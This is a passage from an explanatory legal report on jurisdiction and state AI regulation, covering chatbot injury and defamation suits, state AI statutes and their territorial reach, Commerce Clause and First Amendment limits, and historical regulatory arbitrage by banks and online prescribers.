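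A judgment for a private plaintiff would be a more serious test of shield laws, because *Huntington* treated money paid to a relative for a death as compensation. A Texas man brought such a case in July 2025, suing Coeytaux in federal court under Texas's wrongful death law over pills his former partner had taken. He dropped the claims in June 2026, before the court ruled on them.

The argument over penalties also matters for AI, because attorneys general enforce many state AI laws through civil penalties. A judgment against a developer with no money in the state would raise the same question. A large company with customers and bank accounts everywhere could not rely on this defence, since the state could collect from the company's assets there.

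### The position in December 2026

Texas filed a notice of appeal against Gandin's decision in November 2025. UCLA Law's *Shield Law Challenges* (2026), a list of cases updated in July 2026, dates the appeal to May 2026, which was probably when Texas filed its full argument. By then Texas had also sued Coeytaux and Debra Lynch, a nurse practitioner in Delaware, and both cases were pending. Unlike Carpenter, Coeytaux answered the claims in the Texas court and denied them.

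On 30 September 2026, three other states, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama, took the dispute directly to the U.S. Supreme Court, which can hear suits between states without waiting for lower courts. In their *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint*, they asked the Court to strike down the shield laws of New York, Massachusetts and California. They argued that the laws violate the Full Faith and Credit Clause, the equal sovereignty of the states and the dormant Commerce Clause, and amount to a public nuisance. They cited a report that out-of-state pills account for about 1,000 abortions a month in Louisiana, 700 in Alabama and 300 in Arkansas. The same day, they sued a group of providers in federal court in Louisiana.

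That second suit may weaken the first. In their *Brief in Opposition* (2026), California, Massachusetts and New York argued that the Supreme Court does not need to decide these questions because other courts can. They also argued that the three suing states cannot challenge dozens of provisions as a single unit, and have not shown that any particular provision caused their injuries. *Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court* (Henderson, 2026) reports that 18 Republican attorneys general and 52 members of Congress filed briefs on the other side that week.

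The Court may decline to hear the case. Earlier in 2026 it refused to hear Florida's suit over California's and Washington's licences for lorry drivers (Vladeck, *230. Florida v. California*). Justice Clarence Thomas has argued in a dissent (FindLaw) that the Constitution requires the Court to hear such suits, but a majority has not accepted this.

The Food and Drug Administration could change the federal rules before the litigation ends. It is reviewing the safety of mifepristone, one of the drugs used in these abortions, and whether patients should have to collect it in person. It expects to report in March 2027, according to Lawyers for Good Government's *Reproductive Health Digest (10/15/26)* (2026). Until then, Supreme Court orders keep telehealth prescribing and delivery by mail lawful under federal law.

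### Injuries from chatbots

Chatbot users are more like telehealth patients than like Montaño, because they receive the service at home. In two early decisions, courts applied the tort law of the state where the injured person lived.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* arose from the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed an intense attachment to a companion chatbot. His mother sued the chatbot's developer, a California company, in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the court applied Florida law and let most of the claims proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide the case. The choice of law would have been easy under any of the three tests, because Setzer lived in Florida, used the app there and died there, and little besides the design work had happened in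 California.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia court applied the defamation law of Walters's home state but still ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had not believed the answer, and ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong.

A developer could object, as the South Dakota physician did, that it did nothing in the user's state in particular. The appeals court that decided *Wright* made that objection harder to win in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). Shopify, a Canadian company that processes online payments, had put tracking software on a shopper's phone in California. The court held that Shopify could be sued there because it knew where the phone was, even though it treated shoppers in every state alike. The case was about privacy, but a chatbot company that knows its users'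 locations is in much the same position.

Developers can also try to settle these matters in advance through their terms of service, much as a Lubbock surgeon could with a New Mexico patient. The terms can include a forum clause, which specifies the court, a governing-law clause, which specifies the law, or an arbitration clause, which takes the dispute out of court. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a passenger from Washington sued after slipping on a ship's deck. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a forum clause in the small print on her ticket that required her to sue in Florida. Such clauses in standard terms can therefore cover personal injuries as well as disputes over money.

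In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Jeffery Battle, who lived in Maryland, complained that AI-generated text in the Bing search engine had confused him with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name. In October 2024, a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration under the arbitration clause in Microsoft's services agreement. When a dispute goes to arbitration, no public ruling settles which state's law applies, so other users learn little from the result.

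A governing-law clause failed in a case about a different kind of AI, Facebook's software for recognising faces in photographs. Users in Illinois sued under that state's biometric data law, and the parties agreed to move the case to California, where Facebook's terms required users to sue. The terms also chose California law, which had no equivalent protection. In 2016 the federal court in San Francisco found that the users had accepted the terms, but it applied Illinois law because applying California law would have defeated a fundamental policy of Illinois, which had a greater interest in the dispute. A developer based in Lenient could likewise have to defend itself under Strict's law if a user in Strict sued and Strict had passed that law specifically to protect people like that user.

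Terms of service normally bind only people who have accepted them, so developers may not be able to enforce them against someone who sues for defamation but never used the product. They may also have trouble enforcing them against minors, who can usually cancel a contract. In 2012, however, a federal court in Illinois held a group of teenagers to Facebook's forum clause because they had kept using the site, and transferred their case to California.

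## Whom the state AI laws reach

State attorneys general enforce most of the new state AI laws. A developer's terms of service can send a user's lawsuit to a distant court or to arbitration, but they do not bind an attorney general, who never agreed to them. A state's AI law applies to a developer only if the developer has the link to the state that the statute requires and the Constitution lets the state rely on that link.

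### The link each law requires

In the United States, telemedicine is subject to the law of the state where the patient is. Most state AI laws work in much the same way, although their wording varies. Some protect residents or people who seek a job in the state, and several cover any company that does business there. New York and Illinois also cover AI models developed there.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates technology that uses personal data to help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, insure them or lend them money. It applies to developers and deployers "doing business in Colorado", a phrase it does not define. The people it protects include job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone a company doing business there evaluates for an opportunity in the state. Neither test depends on where the company has its headquarters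 or runs its software.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) reaches further. It covers anyone who promotes, advertises or conducts business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. An Oregon company that never sought Texan customers could fall under the act because some Texans use its app. Almost any developer with a national product has to comply, but the act is permissive because it requires little of them. It mainly forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. An unequal result does not by itself prove intent to discriminate.

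Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 combines several laws, including ones on companion chatbots, frontier models and employment, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). The employment rules apply to employees and job applicants in Connecticut, according to Proskauer Rose (2026), another law firm.

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places most duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. California and New York use similar thresholds. The Illinois act does not cover a developer whose models all stay below the computing threshold, wherever that developer operates.

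The final Illinois text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee each year. Without a current statement, they may not build, offer or run a frontier model wholly or partly in Illinois. The requirement resembles a licence, but it will give Illinois only a register of developers. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and the state's emergency management agency has no power under the act to refuse one because a model is unsafe. A medical board, by contrast, examines an applicant's competence before granting a licence.

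The Illinois duties to publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo audits have no such territorial clause and apply to frontier developers without mentioning Illinois. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's law has an "in whole or in part" clause, that California's does not, and that the clause may help New York defend its law in court. The omission probably matters less than it appears to, because the highest courts of California and Illinois presume that a state statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to.

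### Duties, enforcers and penalties

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers doing business in Colorado | Document the system, notify people, explain adverse decisions, offer human review | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers, for workers and applicants in Connecticut; operators of companion chatbots | Give notice of AI in employment decisions; respond to users' expressions of self-harm | In stages from October 2026 | Attorney general | $5,000 per wilful violation |
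| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with no stated link to California | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | Similar to California's | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
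| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Frontier developers, with an in-state link stated only for the disclosure statement | Similar to California's, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Attorney general; emergency management agency for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Texas TRAIGA | Anyone doing business in Texas, making products Texans use, or developing or deploying AI there | Avoid developing or deploying AI with intent to cause listed harms | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $200,000 per violation |

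The Colorado and Connecticut figures look small because they come from general consumer protection statutes. Colorado counts a separate violation for each consumer, so an employer that failed to explain 500 rejections could owe up to $10 million. Colorado's attorney general must usually give a company sixty days to correct a violation before suing, but not if the violation was knowing or repeated. Holland & Knight (2026) report the same sixty-day period for Connecticut's employment rules.

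Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois then became the first state to require an annual audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

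The three frontier laws still differ in detail. California allows fifteen days to report most critical safety incidents, while Illinois allows 72 hours. A developer can satisfy both states by reporting these incidents within 72 hours.

Advice to companies sometimes goes beyond what a law requires. *Connecticut's New AI Law* (Boudjalis, 2026) recommends that employers audit their tools for bias. Connecticut's employment rules require notice but no audit or assessment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. An audit may still be prudent, because employment discrimination was already illegal.

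### How Colorado replaced its AI act

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024 but publicly urged the legislature to improve it before it took effect. The act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or results caused by an AI system. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

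The duties were to start on 1 February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on changes in spring 2025, and at a special session that August they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. A working group convened by Polis then spent six months on a replacement, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the 2024 act. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing it, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Four days later, the sponsors introduced Senate Bill 26-189. The session was due to close on 13 May, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026).

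The working group had started months before xAI sued, so the suit alone doesn't explain the repeal. The court order probably made it harder for supporters of the old act to hold out for it. Because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, nobody learned whether its duty of care would have reduced discrimination, or whether it would have survived in court.

Trade accounts disagree about the new act, even about when it starts. The act has a safety clause, a declaration that it is needed immediately, and sets its own dates. The attorney general's rulemaking powers began when Polis signed it, and the duties apply to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Braidwood (2026), in *Colorado's AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189*, instead gives a technical effective date of 12 August 2026, which is probably the default for Colorado acts passed in the 2026 session without a safety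 clause.

The new text drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments. Developers must instead tell deployers a system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and how to use it properly. They must also notify deployers of material updates. This partly addresses the risk of a developer changing a model overnight, but the act requires notice only "within a reasonable time".

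A deployer must tell people that it uses such a system, and can do so with a prominent public notice. If the system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, but the deployer must provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers and deployers can still be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. The new act divides fault between them and voids most contract terms that would shift one's share of the liability to the other.

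The act does not cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. Its developer can therefore avoid most of the act through product design and terms of use, without relocating.

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, so companies may have little time to adjust to the final rules. Enforcement may be modest at first. For the fiscal year that includes the start date, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the act, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

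### Moving a hiring tool to Missouri

Suppose a Denver company sells employers in Colorado and Connecticut software that ranks job applicants. It wants to escape Colorado's act, so it moves its headquarters, staff and servers to Missouri, which had enacted no AI laws by the end of 2025.

The move removes none of the company's duties under either law. A Denver hotel that uses the software is still a deployer doing business in Colorado, and it still needs the developer's documentation to explain a rejection. The developer still sells to Colorado employers, which on any ordinary reading is doing business in Colorado. Connecticut's employment rules apply based on where the workers and applicants are, so the developer's old Denver address was never relevant there.

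Colorado's law also applies regardless of where an employer has its headquarters. Coverage depends on whether the employer does business in the state, where the applicant lives and where the job is.

| Applicant lives in | Job is in | Employer does business in Colorado | Colorado's act applies to the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Colorado | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | Missouri | Yes | Yes |
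| Missouri | Colorado | Yes | Yes |
| Missouri | Missouri | Yes | Probably not |
| Colorado | Missouri | No | No |

An employer headquartered in Denver may therefore have no duties under the act to a Missourian who applies for a job in Missouri. The hardest cases are those where it is unclear whether an employer does business in Colorado. A Missouri firm that considers one Colorado applicant probably does not do business there, but a firm that regularly recruits Coloradans for remote work might.

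The act has one exemption that depends on a company's location. Health-care providers that operate from a location in Colorado and are subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the act except when they make employment decisions. A Denver clinic that uses AI to decide which patients to accept has to give them little more than a general notice. A telehealth company in Kansas that treats Coloradans does not get the exemption, so opening a Colorado clinic might reduce its duties.

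Frontier developers have slightly more to gain from moving, because New York and Illinois treat developing a model in the state as grounds for applying their laws. A developer that trained a model in Chicago and kept it for its own researchers would no longer need an Illinois disclosure statement if it moved all that work to Texas. It would need the statement again once it offered the model to Illinois customers, because that counts as deploying the model in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three frontier laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy their models in those states as well as nationwide. That prediction depends on developers' business choices, since nothing forces them to sell in New York. But few developers with more than $500 million in revenue would give up customers in California, New York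 and Illinois to avoid publishing a safety framework.

### What *Pork Producers* left of the territorial limit

The dormant Commerce Clause is the main constitutional limit on the reach of these laws. It restricts state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce. For decades, companies also used it to argue that a state could not regulate commerce beyond its borders, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

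California voters had banned the in-state sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The farmers conceded that the law did not discriminate against them, because California farmers had to meet the same standard. But they argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states.

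All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that the older cases the farmers cited involved states protecting their own businesses or consumers at the expense of other states. He added that many ordinary state laws influence what people do elsewhere, and that a company selling in several states must normally follow the laws of each.

The farmers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats everyone alike can still be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost this point by five votes to four. Some justices in the majority thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against the welfare of pigs, and others thought the farmers had not shown a substantial burden. Six justices wrote or joined opinions that kept the *Pike* test available for laws that do not discriminate,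 so an AI developer could still use it but would need strong evidence.

A state still may not directly regulate a transaction that takes place entirely elsewhere. In June 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, upheld an order blocking a Minnesota law against certain price increases on generic drugs. The court found the law likely to be invalid because it regulated transactions "wholly outside of Minnesota", according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025). If a manufacturer in New Jersey sells pills to a wholesaler in Ohio, which resells them in Minnesota, Minnesota probably cannot set the price of the sale in Ohio. California can refuse pork from pigs kept in cramped pens because its rule applies to sales in California.

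Most of the AI duties resemble the pork law. Colorado regulates decisions about Coloradans and about opportunities in Colorado, and New York regulates models that companies offer to New Yorkers. A developer may have to change its work in Missouri to comply, just as an Iowa farmer had to build bigger pens, but that alone no longer makes a law invalid.

Illinois has a weaker case for one of the duties it imposes. A large frontier developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model. If a developer in Washington used an unreleased model only in Washington, Illinois would be demanding reports about work done entirely outside its borders. Illinois could reply that the report is a condition of offering other models to people in the state, but that argument is plausible only for a company that sells there.

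Colorado's health-care exemption is more open to constitutional challenge than the law's main duties, because *Pork Producers* left intact the ban on discriminating against out-of-state businesses. The exemption covers a provider with a Colorado location but not a Kansas competitor treating the same patients. A court will usually uphold such a difference only if the state has a legitimate purpose that it could not achieve without discriminating. Colorado could remove the discrimination by giving the exemption to every HIPAA-covered provider or to none.

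### xAI and Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

The First Amendment limits what a state may regulate, wherever the company is. If a Minnesota ban on some use of AI violates the right to free speech, it is as invalid against a company in Minneapolis as against one in California. A free-speech claim can therefore remove a duty while the company keeps its customers in the state, which moving usually cannot do.

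Companies can challenge disclosure duties as well as bans under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Frontier developers could cite that decision against a duty to publish a safety framework. They would have a harder case, because describing how a company tests its models for weapons risks is closer to giving ordinary product information than stating an opinion about what counts as hateful is.

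xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in images. The ban, enacted on 7 May 2026, forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. xAI says in its complaint that a company is liable even if it neither knew of nor intended the result (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

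xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and two days later asked for an emergency order. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) lists only free-speech claims. xAI argued that the ban restricts speech on the basis of its content and covers too much lawful expression. The absence of a Commerce Clause claim is understandable, because Minnesota's ban applies equally to local companies and concerns images that users make in the state.

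On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban. He found that xAI had waited almost three months after the ban's enactment to sue, which suggested that it did not fear irreparable harm. He also noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed. A few days later he refused to suspend the ban during xAI's appeal, as Miller (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

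On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted xAI's request to put the ban on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons.

In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because the legislator challenging it had waited sixteen months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges who heard xAI's request evidently did not consider a delay of less than three months reason enough to refuse it. Courts normally consider the strength of an appeal before they suspend a law, so the judges may also have thought that xAI had a reasonable free-speech argument. But the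 order gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence of how the appeal will end.

While the ban was in force, xAI said that it would suspend some features for users in Minnesota (MPR News, 2026). Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that the company's chatbot, Grok, had already changed in the state before Frank ruled. xAI did not need to move its headquarters or servers, and moving them would not have helped, because the ban concerned what Minnesotans could do with the product.

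### How broadly should courts read these limits?

People who favour broad limits on state AI laws worry that California's legislature can affect Ohioans, who have no vote in electing it, if developers publish one safety framework and train one model for the whole country. Compliance costs also grow with each additional state law, and a large developer can afford the lawyers more easily than a startup can.

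This argument was stronger before courts could assume that websites knew their users' locations. In 1997 a federal court in New York blocked a state law against sending sexual material to minors online, partly because a publisher elsewhere had no reliable way to keep New Yorkers off its site. xAI's changes for Minnesota users show that an AI company can now adjust at least some features state by state, even if it sometimes gets a user's location wrong. Safety testing is harder to vary by state because a developer cannot easily train one model for Illinois and another for Indiana. But the pork farmers lost despite a similar complaint, that meat from a single pig goes to customers in many states.

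The argument against broad limits on states' power to regulate conduct in other states is that they would invalidate much accepted law. States apply product liability and consumer protection rules to goods made elsewhere, and they require distant physicians to hold a licence before treating residents by video. If states could not regulate services provided from another state, California could not have prosecuted the Colorado psychiatrist in *Hageseth*. The provider's home state would set the rules for patients in other states, who cannot vote there.

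The narrow reading of the limits is more convincing for duties that depend on a resident, a user or a local job. A company that objects to those duties can stop serving the state, but a rejected applicant in Denver cannot choose which software an employer uses. The objection is stronger when a state regulates work with no local customer or effect, as Illinois might with reports on internal use. It would also be stronger if two states imposed conflicting duties, for example if one required a company to publish test results that another ordered it to keep secret. The California, New York and Illinois laws are too similar to conflict this way, so for now a developer challenging them under *Pike* would have to rely mainly on the cost of compliance.

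## When a developer gains by choosing a permissive state

Choosing a permissive state helps a developer only if the move changes the fact that triggers the stricter rule. The hiring-software company gained nothing by leaving Denver for Missouri, because its duties depended on where employers, workers and applicants were, and they had not moved. American banks found a move that worked in 1980. AI developers have had few chances to do the same, and have more often changed a product or kept it out of a state.

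### Five kinds of move

A developer can move its company or its computing to a permissive state, launch its product there, or have its legal disputes handled there. It can also relabel the service without moving anything, for example by calling a therapy chatbot a "wellness" tool.

| Move | Rules it can escape | Rules it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Relocate the company | Rules that depend on where the provider is based or incorporated | Rules that depend on where users are or where the company does business |
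| Relocate the computing | Rules on building or running a system in the state | The same state's rules on offering the system there |
| Relocate the launch | Bans and permission requirements in the states it avoids | The launch state's rules and federal law |
| Relocate the dispute | An unfavourable court and, sometimes, an unfavourable law in private lawsuits | Suits by attorneys general and by people who never accepted the terms |
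| Relabel the service | Rules that depend on what the provider claims to offer | Rules that depend on what the service does |

Changing a company's state of incorporation can cost almost nothing. Courts apply that state's law to disputes between a company's shareholders and its managers, so a firm whose staff all work in San Francisco can choose Delaware's corporate law by filing papers there. However, Delaware's corporate law does not determine what the firm owes its users.

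Moving the launch to a permissive state is more expensive, because the developer gives up customers in the states it avoids. Doctronic, for example, began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah and was still in talks with Texas, Arizona and Missouri, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026).

### An invented example with three states

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot in three states. State A is the largest market and has the strictest rule.

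| State | Yearly revenue | Yearly cost of meeting its rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 12 |
| B | 30 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 1 |

A version that meets A's rule also meets B's and C's, and a version that meets B's also meets C's. Each version after the first costs an extra 5.

If the provider's location governs, the developer should move to C. It can then sell a version built to C's rule in all three states and net 99 (total revenue of 100 minus 1). It would have netted 88 in A, so the move is worth up to 11 a year.

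If the user's location governs, the developer's address makes no difference. It has to choose among these options:

| Choice | Calculation | Net | Net if A's rule costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell one version, built to A's rule, everywhere | 100 − 12 | 88 | 40 |
| Build a version for each state | 100 − 12 − 4 − 1 − 10 | 73 | 25 |
| Leave A and sell a version built to B's rule in B and C | 50 − 4 | 46 | 46 |

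With the original costs, the developer does best by building one version to A's rule. People in B and C then get a product that meets A's standard, although their own legislatures never required it. If A's rule costs 60, the developer does best by leaving A. The two choices are equally profitable when A's rule costs 54, because that is 50 more than B's rule costs, and A's customers pay 50 in total.

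The developer in this example can therefore move to the most lenient state, build its national product to the strictest state's rule, or withdraw from the strictest state. The location rule determines whether moving is profitable. If it is not, the developer stays in A's market unless complying with A's rule would cost more than that market is worth.

Separate versions are never more profitable than a single version in this example, because the developer pays to comply with A's rule once, however many people use the result. But a strict rule can make a product less attractive. Suppose A's rule removes a popular feature, and selling the A version in B and C would lose a fifth of the revenue there, or 10. The single version would then net 78. A version for A and another for B and C would net 79, so the developer would split the product. xAI had a similar reason to switch off some of Grok's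 features only for users in Minnesota.

### When the strictest market sets the product

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the second outcome in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), where she argued that the EU's rules spread to the rest of the world without treaties because companies that must follow them in Europe often choose to follow them everywhere.

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to spread beyond its borders. The jurisdiction needs a market too valuable for companies to leave, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. It must regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than capital, which strict financial rules may drive elsewhere. Companies must also prefer a single standard to several, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

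A company may have several reasons not to vary its product or conduct by jurisdiction. A merger cannot go ahead in one country but not another. The company may be unable to separate its data systems by location, or may lose economies of scale if it does. It may also not want to tell some customers that it protects them less than others.

Some state AI laws meet the last condition better than others. The strictest state will probably have the most influence over testing and transparency, which developers cannot easily vary by state, and the least over features they can switch off by location.

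A greater difficulty is that State A supplies half the developer's revenue in this example, while California has only about an eighth of the American population. If A supplied only 12 of the 100, the developer would leave once A's rule cost more than 16, rather than 54. A single state can determine what a developer sells nationwide only if compliance is fairly cheap, which it is for a large developer under the current frontier laws. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* similarly warns European lawmakers against overconfidence in their influence.

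American states had this kind of influence before the EU did. The political scientist David Vogel called it the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), an essay critical of most state AI bills, notes that in data privacy the strictest framework has generally become the national standard. It called a true patchwork more likely for AI, because even bills on the same topic took different approaches. Laws on hiring and companion chatbots do differ in this way, but California, New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws on frontier AI.

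### How Citibank moved to South Dakota

The banks' move worked because a federal law, the National Bank Act of 1864, lets a national bank charge the interest allowed in the state where it is "located". In the 1970s the First National Bank of Omaha issued credit cards to Minnesotans at Nebraska's higher rates. A Minneapolis competitor, the Marquette National Bank, had to observe Minnesota's 12 per cent ceiling. It introduced a $10 annual fee to make its cards profitable and lost 40 per cent of its cardholders.

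Marquette sued, and in *Marquette Nat. Bank v. First of Omaha Corp* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Omaha bank was located in Nebraska, the state named in its charter, even when Minnesotans used its cards in Minnesota shops. Nebraska's legislature had in effect set the interest rate for Minnesotans, who could not vote in Nebraska.

*Citibank, Credit Cards, and the Local Politics of National Consumer Finance, 1968–1991* (Vanatta, 2015) describes how Citibank used the ruling. The New York bank had mailed card applications across the country, and four million people had accepted. New York capped its rates at between 12 and 18 per cent, depending on the balance. As inflation rose, the cost of the money Citibank lent went from 6.2 per cent in 1977 to 9 per cent a year later. Administrative costs were also high, so the bank was soon losing money on its card lending, but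 New York's legislature would not raise the cap.

Citibank could open a bank in another state only if that state invited it. Its lawyers looked for states with an interest-rate ceiling of at least 22 per cent and a legislature still in session. They ruled out California, the home of Bank of America, which left Missouri and South Dakota. Missouri's bankers, still angry about the mailed applications, blocked the move. South Dakota had just lifted its ceiling to help local lenders. In March 1980 its legislators voted 97 to 3 to let Citibank in, on condition that it keep to a single office unlikely to attract local customers. Citibank then raised its rate to 19.8 per cent on all balances and added a $20 annual fee, according to PaymentsJournal.

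Delaware soon passed a similar law, and both states benefited. According to the Chicago Fed's *Small States Teach a Big Banking Lesson* (1988), the two states accounted for half of the growth in American banks' card lending between 1980 and 1987. Over the same years, the state and local income taxes that banks paid rose from $3.2 million to $27.2 million in South Dakota, and from $2.4 million to $39.5 million in Delaware.

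Other states gave in, and 44 had loosened or lifted their interest limits by 1983, according to Vanatta. Iowa removed its cap on card rates in 1984, after a major bank indicated it might move its card business. Michigan kept its cap, and several of its largest banking groups set up card subsidiaries in other states.

Competition for banks was not the only reason states removed their interest-rate ceilings, since high inflation made the ceilings hard to keep anyway. The Chicago Fed advised states to compete or lose jobs, but its figures give mixed support. Illinois removed its ceiling in 1981 and had lost about 2,000 banking jobs by 1987, while Wisconsin kept an 18 per cent limit and gained about 1,050. South Dakota and Delaware clearly gained from moving first, but it is much less clear that the states that followed saved any jobs.

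South Dakota's next step showed how a host state can shift the harm from its lenient rules to people elsewhere. In 1983 it allowed banks to own insurance companies, provided they sold the insurance outside the state. The Federal Reserve intervened when Citibank tried to use the law. By 2003, almost three-quarters of the country's credit card loans came from states with 4 per cent of the American population.

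AI developers have no equivalent of the National Bank Act's "located" clause. If Congress gave them one, the developer in the invented example would net 99 by operating from state C, and state A's rule would no longer protect anyone whose developer had moved.

### Prescribing by questionnaire

Online prescribers got around strict states' rules without any such law. GAO, Congress's auditor, identified 54 websites in *Internet Pharmacies* (2000) that issued prescriptions based on an online questionnaire, usually for about $75. Of the 45 state medical boards that answered GAO's survey, 39 considered this below the standard of good medical practice. The patient's state could apply its own law, as California later did to the Colorado psychiatrist in *Hageseth*, so moving to a lenient state gave a prescriber little legal protection.

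The sites relied mainly on being hard to trace. Only one of the 54 named the physician who reviewed the questionnaires, and more than half of the boards had trouble identifying and locating such physicians. A state that traced a site and won in court could stop it only within that state. After six attorneys general sued, at least 18 online pharmacies stopped selling to residents of those states, but they could still sell elsewhere.

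In the invented example, a developer can profit from hiding violations even when the user's location determines which state's law applies. If it ignores A's and B's rules and sells C's version everywhere, it nets 99 instead of 88 until it is caught. If the chance of being caught in a year is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 110 to make compliance more profitable. This is breaking the law rather than regulatory arbitrage, because no lighter rule applies to the users in A and B.

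The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2007* (2008) cites testimony from a Drug Enforcement Administration official that 34 known or suspected rogue sites dispensed more than 98 million doses of hydrocodone products in 2006. It also cites a finding that some states had weak laws, lax enforcement or both. A prescriber licensed in one of those states had less to fear from the home board, which was often the only authority that could revoke the licence.

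Congress responded with the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, named after a California teenager who died of an overdose of drugs he had bought online. The act generally requires practitioners to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing controlled drugs over the internet, with exceptions for telemedicine.

According to Health Law Advisor, Utah began licensing providers in 2010 to prescribe and dispense certain drugs online, but in 2023 its legislature passed a bill to repeal this permissive scheme and forbid prescribing based on a questionnaire alone.

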